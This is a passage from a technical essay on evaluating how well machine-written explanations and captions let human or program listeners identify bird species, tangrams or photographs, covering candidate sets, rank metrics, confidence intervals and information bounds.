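The choice of model matters too. Wright and Suhr compared two models as listeners for descriptions of objects in photographs. CogVLM-Grounding, which an earlier study had found to be the best at this task, rarely found the right object when the descriptions were long. Qwen2.5-VL did much better on them. Wright and Suhr suspect that CogVLM-Grounding's training had favoured short, human-written descriptions. A tester who had used CogVLM-Grounding would have wrongly concluded that the wordier speakers described objects badly.

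### People

Most explanations are meant for people, but human listeners cost money, get bored and differ in what they know. Those who don't know the species need pictures to choose from, and those who don't know what a nape is need a diagram. Hendricks and colleagues used experienced bird watchers for part of their evaluation because an average person may not notice that a correct sentence also fits many other species.

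People also infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three friends: one has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. "My friend with glasses" describes two of them, but most people would choose the one without the hat, reasoning that the speaker would have mentioned a hat.

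The rational speech act model, a standard account of this kind of reasoning, quantifies the inference. It starts from a literal listener, who picks at random among the friends that fit the word. This listener has a 1/2 chance of finding the friend with both items after hearing "glasses", and a chance of 1 after hearing "hat". A speaker who chooses words in proportion to these chances says "glasses" one time in three for that friend and every time for the friend with only glasses. If both friends were equally likely to start with, a listener who knows how the speaker chooses and hears "glasses" should favour the friend without the hat by 1 to 1/3, or 75% to 25%.

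That inference is sound only if the speaker was given the alternatives, and the 2016 speaker has no list of rival species. A person who reads "nearly all black with a short pointy bill" and assumes that a red eye would have been mentioned will rule out the bronzed cowbird without good reason. Human testers should therefore be told whether the text was written with their candidate classes in view.

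Listeners may also improve during a test. In a study that Bingham describes, pairs of people playing a description game with the same figures improved from 78% to 96% correct over six rounds. If each participant reads many texts from one speaker, some of that speaker's success may come from familiarity, so mixing speakers and not repeating candidates is safer.

### Measuring the listener's ceiling on human text

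Before using a program to score a speaker, a tester should measure how well it identifies classes from human-written text. The 2016 sentence classifier scores 22% on such text. A speaker's text that scored 20% with this listener would therefore be nearly as identifiable as human text, even though 20% sounds like failure on its own.

We cannot tell from the 22% whether the errors came from vague sentences, as Hendricks and colleagues suspect, or from a classifier that missed clues. Giving the same sentences to people would help separate these two causes, but the paper reports no such test.

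Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, reports both figures for a different task. The candidates are twelve tangrams, black silhouettes made by arranging the same seven geometric pieces. In the original game, one person described a figure and another had to find it, with messages such as "lady facing right diamond head". People were right 77% of the time from the description alone and 80% of the time with discussion. Bingham gave the first message of each trial to six models that match text with images. Their accuracy ranged from 15% to 39%, while guessing would give 8.3%. The descriptions clearly contained enough information for a person, so the low accuracy was due to the models.

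Scores varied widely among the six models. CLIP scored 18% in its smaller version and 26% in its larger one. SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but uses a different training objective, scored 32% and 39%. Instructions also affected the scores, and the smaller CLIP fell from 18% to 12% when Bingham embedded each description in phrases such as "a black tangram silhouette of". The tester therefore has to measure the ceiling again after changing either the model or the instructions.

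Bingham also built a listener that runs an image search for the message and compares the results with each silhouette, using older shape-matching methods rather than a learned image representation. It scored 44.3%, compared with 43.0% for the larger SigLIP on the same trials. Bingham reports 991 trials, but the confidence intervals are so wide that they fit a sample of about 170. The result is best read as a tie, and both listeners score far below people.

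"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because machine text can score higher than human text. This happens easily when the listener also supplied the speaker's reward. The 2016 speaker's sentences, for example, scored more than twice as high as the human ones with the sentence classifier. It can also happen with human listeners if the human text was written for another purpose. The human captions used by Dessì and colleagues in 2023 came from text attached to pictures on web pages, such as "digital art selected for the #". People found the right picture from 42.8% of these captions and from 47.6% of those by a captioner trained with CLIP as its listener. The best human benchmark comes from writers who were trying to identify the same target among the same candidates, as the writers of CUB-Justify were.

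### All species, look-alikes or two pictures

The captioner of Vedantam and colleagues, when it ignored the rival species, wrote "A small sized bird has a very long and pointed bill" for a rufous hummingbird. Suppose this sentence fits four of the 200 species equally well, all of them hummingbirds, and the listener guesses among the candidates that fit.

| Candidate set | Candidates that fit | Correct first choice | Correct by blind guessing |
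|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 species | 4 | 25% | 0.5% |
| The four hummingbirds | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Rufous and ruby-throated hummingbird | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Rufous hummingbird and Laysan albatross | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Against all 200 species the sentence is fifty times better than guessing, and against the albatross it is perfect. Among hummingbirds it is worthless.

Mean rank can mislead in the same way. If a text identifies the bird only as one of CUB's 25 warblers, the listener will rank the right species anywhere from 1st to 25th, or 13th on average. That looks impressive among 200 species, where guessing gives an average rank of 100.5, but guessing among the 25 warblers also gives 13.

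With all 200 species as options, the tester need not decide in advance which confusions matter, but much of the score comes from ruling out birds that nobody would confuse with the target. A set of look-alikes is closer to the problem a bird watcher faces, but it assumes the text has already led the listener to the right group. The two scores together are more informative than either alone.

Any reported accuracy also has to come with the number of candidates. Bingham tested the larger CLIP on a second collection, of 1,013 tangrams. It picked the right tangram 25.3% of the time from twelve random candidates and 1.7% of the time from all 1,013. The lower accuracy is further above chance, at 17 times the guessing rate for 1,013 candidates, compared with three times the rate for twelve.

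Easy candidates can hide differences between speakers. In one of Wright and Suhr's test sets, each photograph contains several objects that resemble the target. People identified the target from 84.8% of human-written descriptions and 62.8% of descriptions by Molmo before any extra training, a gap of 22 points. In another set, whose photographs each contain a single prominent object, the figures were 93.5% and 88.3%, a gap of 5 points.

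One way to find look-alikes is to match the last word of the birds' names, as in CUB-Justify. This is simple but treats all warblers as equally similar. For everyday photographs, Vedantam and colleagues used a network to find the picture with the most similar features. Other researchers have used neighbouring video frames, which may differ only in the position of a hand.

Choosing between two pictures also differs slightly from choosing between two species. If the listener sees the same photograph the speaker described, "a bird on a branch, facing left" may be enough to pick it out, even though it doesn't help identify the species. Showing a different photograph of the same species would remove this shortcut. But the original photograph can expose some false statements, because a listener who reads about a red spot on the head and sees none has a reason to choose the other picture.

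The tester must also decide which answer counts as right when the classifier makes a mistake. In one of Hendricks and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a Laysan albatross as a cactus wren, and the explanation mentions spots and a long pointed beak. A listener who answers "cactus wren" has understood the explanation but misidentified the bird. Hendricks and colleagues avoided the problem by applying their main metrics only to correctly classified pictures, though they report the same trends for all pictures.

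Teneggi and colleagues treat the classifier's prediction as the right answer, even if it is wrong. Their speaker chooses from a fixed list of claims, such as a bird's colours, and marks each as true or false. Training favours explanations with a high value of

fidelity(u, x) + α P(ŷ | u)

where *u* is the explanation, *x* the picture and *ŷ* the classifier's prediction. The first term depends on the share of the claims that agree with the picture's annotations. The second is the probability that the listener, seeing only the explanation, gives to the predicted class, and α sets how much this counts. In their study with people, the resulting explanations helped human listeners to recover the classifier's predictions. This makes the test more relevant to someone who wants to know what the classifier will output, but the claims need not be the ones that drove the prediction.

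### Tests with people

The following tests compare ordinary machine text with machine text that training or selection has made more discriminative. All the listeners were people.

| Test | Task | Guessing | Ordinary text | Discriminative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and Klein | Two cartoon scenes | 50% | 64% | 81% |
| Hendricks and colleagues | Two bird photographs, at least 4 of 5 people right | 18.75% | 52% | 56% |
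| Vedantam and colleagues, easy pairs | Two everyday photographs | 50% | 74.6% | 89.0% |
| Vedantam and colleagues, hard pairs | Two everyday photographs | 50% | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| Dessì and colleagues, 2023 | Ten similar web photographs | 10% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Wright and Suhr | One object in a photograph, at least 2 of 3 people right | varies | 75.2% | 86.0% |

The only test with bird pictures has by far the smallest gain. Hendricks and colleagues showed one picture from each of the 200 species beside another picture, with a sentence from either the description speaker or the full explanation speaker. Five crowd workers chose which picture the sentence fitted, and the answer counted as correct if at least four of them chose the right one.

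Both kinds of sentence were useful to the workers, since 56% and 52% are well above the pass rate that guessing would give under the four-out-of-five rule. Five people guessing between two pictures can answer in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. All five are right in one of these and exactly four are right in five, so guessing passes 6/32 = 18.75% of the time. If every picture were equally hard and every worker had the same chance *p* of being right, the share of pictures that pass would be 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. This equals 56% when *p* is about 71.5%, and 52% when *p* is about 69.6%.

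The difference between explanations and descriptions is much less secure. The explanations succeeded for 112 of the 200 pictures (56%) and the descriptions for 104 (52%), a difference of eight pictures. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, more than the four-point gap. Both conditions used the same pictures, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper does not report how often the two sentences for a picture led to different outcomes. It also does not report how similar the second bird was. This test supports the claim that people can use the explanations, but gives only weak evidence that they are better than descriptions.

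Vedantam and colleagues' gains on everyday photographs are much larger, partly because of how they chose the pairs. For the easy pairs, they matched each of 1,000 photographs with its nearest neighbour according to an image network. For the hard pairs, they ran the ordinary captioner on neighbouring photographs and kept the 1,000 pairs whose captions shared the most words. In 539 of these pairs the captions were identical. Nobody can reliably pick the right photograph when both get the same caption, so the ordinary captioner's 52.5% was almost guaranteed. The 22-point gain on hard pairs shows that the new method can separate photographs on which the old one fails, but it overstates the gain to expect on a random set of similar photographs. The 14-point gain on easy pairs is a fairer estimate, because those pairs were chosen without using the captioner's output.

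In Wright and Suhr's test, participants heard each description through a speech synthesiser, could then reveal the written text, and clicked on the object they thought it meant. Each participant did up to 40 trials, five of them with human-written descriptions, and Wright and Suhr excluded anyone who got fewer than four of those five right. This removes inattentive listeners without considering their results on the machine-written descriptions. The audio also exposed a defect that was easy to miss in the written output. One speaker model had begun to insert extra spaces, sometimes in the middle of words, which affected their pronunciation.

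### Where programs and people disagree

The sharpest disagreement comes from *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022), in which either CLIP or a person had to pick the target from ten frames of the same video scene. The human captions were written by people who had seen all ten frames and tried to single out one. The machine captions came from ClipCap, an off-the-shelf captioner that saw only the target.

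CLIP found the right frame from 27.9% of the machine captions and 17.4% of the human ones over the whole set. Dessì and colleagues then tested people on both kinds of caption, using a subset in which CLIP had been right for exactly half of the machine captions. People found the right frame from 54.3% of the human captions, compared with 16.3% for CLIP. They found it from 12.8% of the machine captions, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. CLIP's 50% on those machine captions results from how the subset was selected, so its 27.9% on the whole set is a fairer comparison, though still more than twice the rate for people.

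The machine captions were short and often wrong, so it is surprising that CLIP could use them at all. Dessì and colleagues tested whether CLIP was only ruling out the frames furthest from the target in time. When they left only the target and its two nearest frames, CLIP was still right 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ClipCap uses CLIP's own image encoder, which may help explain why its captions carry clues that CLIP can pick up but people can't. The experiment covers only this one pair of programs, but a tester who relied on CLIP would have preferred captions that were nearly useless to people.

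The 2023 experiment, which trained ClipCap further with a reward from CLIP, had a better outcome. CLIP found the right photograph among 100 for 94.4% of the new captions, up from 82.5%. People also did better with the new captions, as the table above shows, so the captioner had not merely learned to exploit CLIP. CLIP did about as well with the original machine captions (82.5%) as with human captions (81.6%), but people did clearly worse with the original machine captions (36.2%) than with the human ones (42.8%). People chose among ten similar candidates and CLIP among 100 random ones, which could account for part of this difference.

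Wright and Suhr made the most recent comparison, using both people and Qwen2.5-VL as listeners for the same speakers. The speakers below are human writers, Molmo without extra training, and three versions of Molmo trained with different rewards.

| Speaker | People | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| Molmo, rewarded if a second Molmo finds the object | 86.0% | 61.9% |
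| Molmo, rewarded if the predicted gaze ever reaches the object | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Molmo without extra training | 75.2% | 45.7% |
| Molmo, rewarded for the words up to the first predicted glance at the object | 73.3% | 54.2% |

The two columns use different criteria. A person only had to click somewhere inside the box around the object, while Qwen2.5-VL had to draw a box that overlapped well with the true one. Qwen2.5-VL's lower scores are therefore expected, but the drop ranges from 3.5 points for human text to 29.5 points for the untrained Molmo.

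The speakers' order also changes with the listener. The speaker in the last row came third with Qwen2.5-VL and last with people. On a combined measure of success and brevity, it was the best of all nine machine speakers with Qwen2.5-VL, but not with people. Wright and Suhr think its training rewarded descriptions that made the predicted gaze pass over the object without settling there. After first reaching the object, the gaze stayed on it only 37% of the time. Across the nine machine speakers, the two listeners' rankings match on the best two but differ on most of the others. The rank correlation between their success rates is about 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order.

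### When a program can stand in for people

A listener program must score well on human text, but that is not enough. Qwen2.5-VL came within four points of people on human descriptions and still ranked the machine speakers differently than people did. The tester also needs to show people a sample of the machine text, with the same candidates, and check whether the program ranks the speakers as they do. The program should not have supplied the speaker's reward, and preferably should not share an image encoder with the speaker.

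Most of the program listeners discussed here are small or several years old. Stronger current models may agree with people more closely, which would raise the ceiling. But a more knowledgeable listener could also diverge from people in a new way, by recognising a species from clues that a beginner could not use, so the comparison on machine text is still the relevant check.

Programs are most useful where human tests become too expensive. A tester using separate pictures for each kind of sentence would need about 2,400 pictures per kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 56% against 52% at the usual 5% significance level. With five workers per picture, that is 24,000 judgements. A program can make that many cheaply, and if it has passed the check against people, it can narrow a long list of speakers to a few. People should still make the final comparison when the gap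 is this small, because a slight bias in the program could reverse the result.

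## Computing mean rank and top-k accuracy

Once the tester has a listener and a candidate set, computing the scores takes only simple arithmetic, but choices such as how to treat ties and what to average over can change which speaker scores higher. Much of the careful work on these choices comes from link prediction, in which a program fills a gap in a database of facts, such as the capital of Kenya, by ranking every possible entry. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, note that their analysis applies directly to other tasks scored by rank.

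### From scores to ranks

The tester ranks the candidates by the scores the listener gave them for the text, but equal scores leave the order undetermined. Suppose the text is "nearly all black with a short pointy bill" and the bird is a bronzed cowbird. Of five candidates, the listener gives 0.42 to Brewer's blackbird, 0.38 each to the bronzed cowbird, shiny cowbird and fish crow, and 0.05 to the painted bunting. The right class could then be second, third or fourth.

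*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues, 2020) reports that published code handles such ties differently. Some programs use the best possible position, some use the worst, and many use whatever order the sorting routine produces. The paper recommends averaging the best and worst positions, which gives 3 here. The choice matters most for bad listeners. A listener that gives all 200 species the same score would get a perfect mean rank of 1 under the best-position rule, but 100.5 under the averaging rule.

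Ties are likely when the listener is a multimodal model that rates each species out of ten. A model asked for a ranked list may stop before it has ranked every species. If it names ten species out of 200 and leaves out the right one, the tester can treat the other 190 as tied for places 11 to 200, which gives the right species a rank of 105.5.

Averaging top-*k* accuracy over the possible orderings is fairer than computing it from the averaged rank. The cowbird is among the first three in two of its three possible positions, so it should count as two thirds of a hit at *k* = 3, whereas its averaged rank of 3 would count as a full hit.

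### The metrics and their chance levels

With *n* texts, and *rᵢ* as the rank of the right class for text *i*, the usual metrics are

mean rank = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

top-k accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ ≤ k]

mean reciprocal rank = (1/n) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where 1[rᵢ ≤ k] is 1 if the right class is among the first *k* and 0 otherwise. The median rank is the middle value when the ranks are in order. Lower is better for the mean and median rank, and higher is better for the other two.

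A listener that ranks the classes at random puts the right class in each of the *N* positions with probability 1/*N*. Its expected mean rank is therefore (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, its expected top-*k* accuracy is *k*/*N*, and its expected mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N.

| Candidates | Mean rank | Top-1 | Top-5 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 0.75 |
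| 20 | 10.5 | 5% | 25% | 0.18 |
| 200 | 100.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.007 |

Hoyt and colleagues give the chance level for the mean reciprocal rank as (ln N)/(N − 1). This formula treats rank as continuous, so it slightly underestimates the chance level, giving 0.027 for 200 candidates.

If the number of candidates, *N*, varies from text to text, chance top-1 accuracy is the average of 1/*N* over the texts. *N* varies if each bird's candidates are the species that share the last word of its name, since those groups differ in size. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), a study of how well models match pictures with phrases about position, had up to 21 candidates per query. Chance was 4.8% for the queries with all 21 but 7.9% over the whole set, because some queries had fewer.

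### When the metrics disagree

Suppose two speakers each write five texts, and the listener ranks the right class among 200 species.

| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 4, 13, 180 | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 |
| Mean rank | 40 | 12 |
| Median rank | 4 | 12 |
| Top-1 | 20% | 0% |
| Top-5 | 60% | 0% |
| Top-20 | 80% | 100% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Speaker B has a much better mean rank, but speaker A does better on most of the other measures. A's mean rank is 40 because of a single text, whose rank of 180 contributes 36 of those points. Without that text, A's mean rank would be 5.

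Which speaker is better depends on how the reader will use the text. If an app turns a description into a shortlist of five species, top-5 accuracy is the right measure, and A is better. An expert who will compare twenty candidates with a photograph mainly needs the list to include the right species, and with B it always does. If the text alone must identify the species, only top-1 accuracy matters, and neither speaker does well. The tester should choose *k* before looking at the results, because here A scores higher at *k* = 10 and B at *k* = 16.

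Mean rank helps find failures that top-*k* accuracy hides. With *k* = 5, ranks of 6 and 180 both count as misses, although the text with rank 180 may describe the wrong bird altogether. Berrendorf and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both metrics.

The mean reciprocal rank is a compromise that gives most weight to the first few places. But moving a text from first place to second lowers its score by 0.5, and moving it from second to last lowers it by slightly less. Two texts with ranks 1 and 100 therefore average 0.505, marginally better than two texts that both rank second. The information retrieval researcher Norbert Fuhr has argued that nobody should average reciprocal ranks, because they only put results in order and the distances between them have no meaning. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) develops this argument. Tetsuya Sakai, another researcher, replied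 that the argument would also rule out many metrics that have proved useful in practice. *MS MARCO* (2021), an account of a large search benchmark, accepts that the objection is valid, though the benchmark's leaderboard used the mean reciprocal rank as its main metric. The median rank avoids the problem because it depends only on order. A tester who reports the mean reciprocal rank should at least report the median and a top-*k* accuracy beside it.

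Mean rank and top-5 accuracy also disagree in published results on birds. One of the speakers that Noble and Ilinykh tested had a mean rank of 111, which is worse than guessing, but a top-5 accuracy of 4.1%, which is better than guessing. Another had a better mean rank, 94, but a lower top-5 accuracy, 2.1%. But the reported spread for the 4.1% figure is 4.8 points, so the disagreement may be noise.

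### Why different candidate sets give incomparable scores

Subtracting or dividing by the chance level looks like an easy way to compare a test on 20 species with a test on 200. For mean rank it partly works. Berrendorf and colleagues define an adjusted index,

1 − (mean rank − 1) / (chance mean rank − 1)

which is 1 for perfect ranking, 0 for guessing and −1 if the right class always comes last. Speaker A scores 1 − 39/99.5 = 0.61 and speaker B scores 0.89. When the paper evaluated one unchanged model on larger and larger test sets, which also meant more candidates, its mean rank rose almost in proportion while the index hardly moved.

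A formula from Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, shows why. Suppose the right class has rank *r* among all *N* candidates, and the tester keeps it and draws *m* of the others at random. Each one drawn has a probability of (r − 1)/(N − 1) of outranking the right class, so the expected new rank is

1 + m(r − 1)/(N − 1)

The expected new rank increases linearly with the old one. So if speaker A's mean rank is worse than speaker B's among 200 species, it will also be worse, on average, among the correct species and 19 others chosen at random. In that smaller set, the expected mean ranks are 4.7 for A and 2.1 for B.

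Top-5 accuracy, by contrast, can reverse the order of two speakers when the list gets shorter, even with the same texts and the same listener. A bird that ranked 13th among 200 will very probably be in the top five among a random 20, while the one that ranked 180th almost certainly won't be. Speaker A's expected top-5 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and speaker B's from 0% to more than 99%.

Repeating the draw does not help, because this is a bias, not random noise. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) reports such a reversal in real data. Mean reciprocal rank over all items ordered three recommenders A, C, B, but with 100 sampled items the order was B, A, C.

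Hoyt and colleagues extend the chance adjustment to top-*k* accuracy, as (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), and to the mean reciprocal rank. This gives random guessing a score of zero but does not remove the effect just described. In Bingham's test on the larger tangram collection, the adjusted accuracy of the larger CLIP is 0.18 with twelve candidates and 0.016 with all 1,013, more than a tenfold difference for the same listener and shapes.

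Predicting a score on a long list from one on a short list is just as risky. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) describes a rule for listeners that score each class separately. For each text, the tester estimates the probability *C* that the right class outscores one random wrong class. The expected accuracy among *k* classes is the average of *C*ᵏ⁻¹ over the texts. If every text has *C* = 0.99, accuracy is 99% with two candidates and 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 13.5%, with 200. If instead half the texts have *C* = 1 and the other half 0.98, accuracy is still 99% with two candidates but 51% with 200, so the average score with two candidates does not determine the score with 200. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) adds that such predictions assume the classes are a random sample from one population. A hand-picked group of hummingbirds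 does not meet that assumption.

A tester can't always combine scores from two halves of a candidate list into a score for the full list. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) gives an example, adapted here to birds. Suppose two speakers each write two texts, and the tester ranks the right class against the warblers and then, separately, against all other species. For speaker X's first text, one non-warbler outranks the right class, and for its second, one warbler does. For speaker Y's first text, no bird outranks the right class, and for its second, one warbler and one non-warbler do. Both speakers have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.75 in each half. On the full list, X's ranks are 2 and 2, for a score of 0.50, and Y's are 1 and 3, for a score of 0.67. Their mean ranks are equal in each half and therefore on the full list, because the number of birds that outrank the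 right class on the full list is the sum of the numbers in the two halves.

None of these corrections accounts for how similar the candidates are, so two speakers are comparable only if they are tested with the same listener and candidates.

### Averaging over pictures or over classes

A tester can average over all texts equally, or average within each class and then across classes. Suppose 27 of 30 texts succeed for one species and 1 of 10 succeeds for another. The average over texts is 28/40, or 70%, while the average over classes is 50%. The average over texts estimates success on a picture drawn from this collection, whereas the average over classes estimates success on a typical species and keeps a few species with many pictures from dominating the result. Hoyt and colleagues warn of the same problem in databases where a few entries occur in many facts.

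CUB has nearly the same number of images for most species, so the two averages should usually be close. They can differ if the tester drops images the classifier got wrong. Hard species then lose more images than easy ones, so an average over texts gives hard species less weight.

### Which texts count as independent

The definition speaker of Hendricks and colleagues gives every picture of a species the same sentence. If there are 30 pictures of each of 200 species, the results file has 6,000 rows but only 200 distinct texts. At an accuracy of 20%, treating the rows as independent gives a 95% margin of about ±1 percentage point. The correct margin, based on the 200 distinct texts, is about ±5.5 points.

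A speaker that takes the image as input writes different sentences for different photographs, but these are not fully independent either. If people rarely mention what sets a species apart, most texts about that species will fail. The standard correction divides the number of texts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of texts per class and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two texts about the same class. With 30 texts per class and a correlation of 0.2, 6,000 texts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones.

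In Noble and Ilinykh's test, the listener learned 20 new species from one description each and then sorted 119 photographs of them. Noble and Ilinykh repeated this with five separate groups of species and averaged the results first over classes and then over groups. Each speaker's result depends on 100 descriptions, so the test is smaller than the number of photographs suggests.

### Confidence intervals

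The bootstrap accounts for this dependence without needing a formula for it. The tester draws 200 species at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the texts for each drawn species. The tester then recomputes the metric and repeats the process several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The listener still chooses among all 200 candidates, since the resampling only affects which texts count towards the average. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching pictures with text, resamples photographs in this way, keeping all the captions of a photograph together in each of 5,000 draws.

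To compare two speakers, the tester should use the same resampled species for both and record the difference each time. Difficult species lower both scores, and pairing removes this shared variation. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out that resampling by class does not change the weighting, so the tester still has to decide whether to average over texts or over classes.

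Texts may be related in more than one way. *Discarded or Unreachable?* had 27,551 queries about 18,210 images and 1,073 pairs of object categories. It resampled separately by image and by category pair, then reported the wider of the two intervals. Someone testing bird explanations could do the same with species and groups of similar species, such as warblers and gulls.

The bootstrap fails for small samples with extreme results. Speaker B had no top-5 hits in five texts, so every resample also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *MuninAI* (2026) checks such cases with the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still works near 0% and 100%. It gives 0% to 43% for no hits in five, and 23% to 88% for speaker A's three hits in five. The intervals overlap, so five texts are too few to show that A is better, even with a gap of 60 percentage points.

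These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of species. A different listener or candidate set could move the score well outside them. If the tester wants to know only about these 200 species, not birds in general, resampling species overstates the uncertainty. It is then better to resample the pictures within each species, unless the speaker has one fixed sentence per species, in which case there is nothing to resample.

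### How much the text reveals about the class

Accuracy also gives a lower bound on how much information the texts carry about the class. A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 200 equally frequent species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits.

Suppose a listener that reads only the text names the wrong species with probability *e*. Someone who knows the listener's guess could learn the right species in two steps. The first is to ask whether the guess was right, which takes on average at most

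h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. If it was wrong, naming one of the other 199 species takes at most log₂ 199 = 7.64 more, and this happens in a share *e* of cases. The uncertainty left after hearing the guess is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂ 199. This is Fano's inequality, which *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) states together with the step needed here. The guess depends only on the text, so it cannot contain more information about the class than the text does. Hence

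information in the text ≥ log₂ 200 − h(e) − e log₂ 199

The sentence classifier of Hendricks and colleagues identified the species from 59.13% of the full explanation speaker's texts and 22.32% of the description speaker's. For the full explanation speaker, *e* is 0.4087, *h*(*e*) is 0.98 and *e* log₂ 199 is 3.12, so the texts carry at least 7.64 − 0.98 − 3.12, or about 3.5 bits. For the description speaker, the lower bound is 7.64 − 0.77 − 5.93, or about 0.9 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most that of a choice among about 17 equally likely species for the full explanation speaker and about 104 for the description speaker.

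*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler and slightly weaker version. Rearranging it shows that the texts carry at least (accuracy × log₂ 200) − 1 bits of information, which gives lower bounds of 3.5 and 0.7 bits.

The bound holds for any listener that is given only the text, as long as the measured accuracy is close to the true accuracy and the classes are equally frequent. If the listener were also given the photograph, the bound would apply to the text and photograph together.

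The true amount of information may be far higher than the bound. Suppose every text narrows the choice from 200 species to two equally likely ones. Each text then carries 6.64 bits, but no listener can be right more than half the time, and at 50% accuracy Fano's inequality guarantees only 2.8 bits. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that the bound can be a vast underestimate and describes an alternative that uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the listener gives each answer for each class. In the two-species example, this method would recover all 6.64 bits because the table shows that the errors always fall on the same rival. But with 200 species the table has 40,000 cells, and filling them reliably takes a very large number of texts.

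For the same reason, the figures of 3.5 and 0.9 do not prove that the explanations carry more information than the descriptions. Both are minimums, and the descriptions might contain clues that the sentence classifier missed.

The bits also measure only information about the class. The full explanation speaker receives the predicted label, so it could in principle reach 7.64 bits without using the photograph, by writing a different meaningless word for each species.

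## Scores of the 2016 bird explanations, and how often they were true of the picture

Hendricks and colleagues could not fairly judge their full explanation speaker with the sentence classifier, because they had trained the speaker to score well with it. They built two other measures, class similarity and class rank, from CIDEr. The full speaker scored best on both, and two experienced bird watchers also gave its sentences the best average ranking. In 2018, three of the same researchers had people compare sentences from this speaker with the photographs. Nearly half of the sentences contained at least one phrase that didn't fit the bird.

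### Class similarity and class rank

CIDEr compares a generated sentence with human ones by their word sequences, from single words up to sequences of four. In *CIDEr* (2014), Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh give each sequence in a sentence the weight

(its share of the sentence's sequences) × log(number of pictures / number of pictures whose human sentences contain it)

If people use "red eye" to describe 20 of 1,000 pictures and "black bird" to describe 400, the logarithms of 1,000/20 and 1,000/400 are 3.91 and 0.92, so "red eye" counts about four times as much. The weights turn each sentence into a vector. CIDEr takes the cosine between two vectors and averages it over the human sentences and the four sequence lengths. The cosine is 1 for identical sentences and 0 for sentences with no sequence in common. Papers usually report the result multiplied by a constant.

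A generated sentence is ordinarily compared with the human sentences for the same picture. For class similarity, Hendricks and colleagues instead compared it with all the human sentences for the species. They noticed that a model with better grammar would score higher on this measure even if its text were no more specific to the class. For class rank, they therefore compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species, one species at a time, and recorded the rank of the correct species. Better grammar raises all 200 similarities, so it should have little effect on their order.

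An example shows another weakness of class similarity. Suppose again that three in ten people who describe a bronzed cowbird mention its red eye and the other seven mention its short bill, while everyone who describes a shiny cowbird mentions the short bill. Everyone also writes "black bird", and "short bill" appears in the descriptions of 300 pictures in 1,000. If we count only these two-word phrases, the similarities are as follows:

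| Text about a bronzed cowbird | Similarity to bronzed cowbird | Similarity to shiny cowbird | Rank of bronzed cowbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black bird", "short bill" | 0.74 | 1.00 | 2 |
| "black bird", "red eye" | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1 |

The generic text has the higher class similarity because it matches what most people wrote, but the text that mentions the red eye has the better class rank. This makes class rank the more useful measure. It is also a listener test, with CIDEr as the listener and all 200 species as candidates.

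Class rank is only partly independent of the reward, however, because the sentence classifier learned from the same human sentences that class rank uses for comparison. If a speaker learns to use words that raise the classifier's reward, its sentences will often also become more similar, by CIDEr, to those for the right species.

Hendricks and colleagues applied both measures to correctly classified pictures, which at an accuracy of 84% would be about 4,900 of the 5,794 in the test set. The predicted label for these pictures is the right answer, and three of the five speakers receive it as input.

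### What the scores show

The table gives the results from the conference version of the paper, ordered by class rank. Lower is better in the last two columns and higher is better in the others. The definition speaker receives only the label, and the description speaker receives only the picture.

| Speaker | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (1–200) | Expert rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
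| Explanation (full model) | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |
| Definition | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Description | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |

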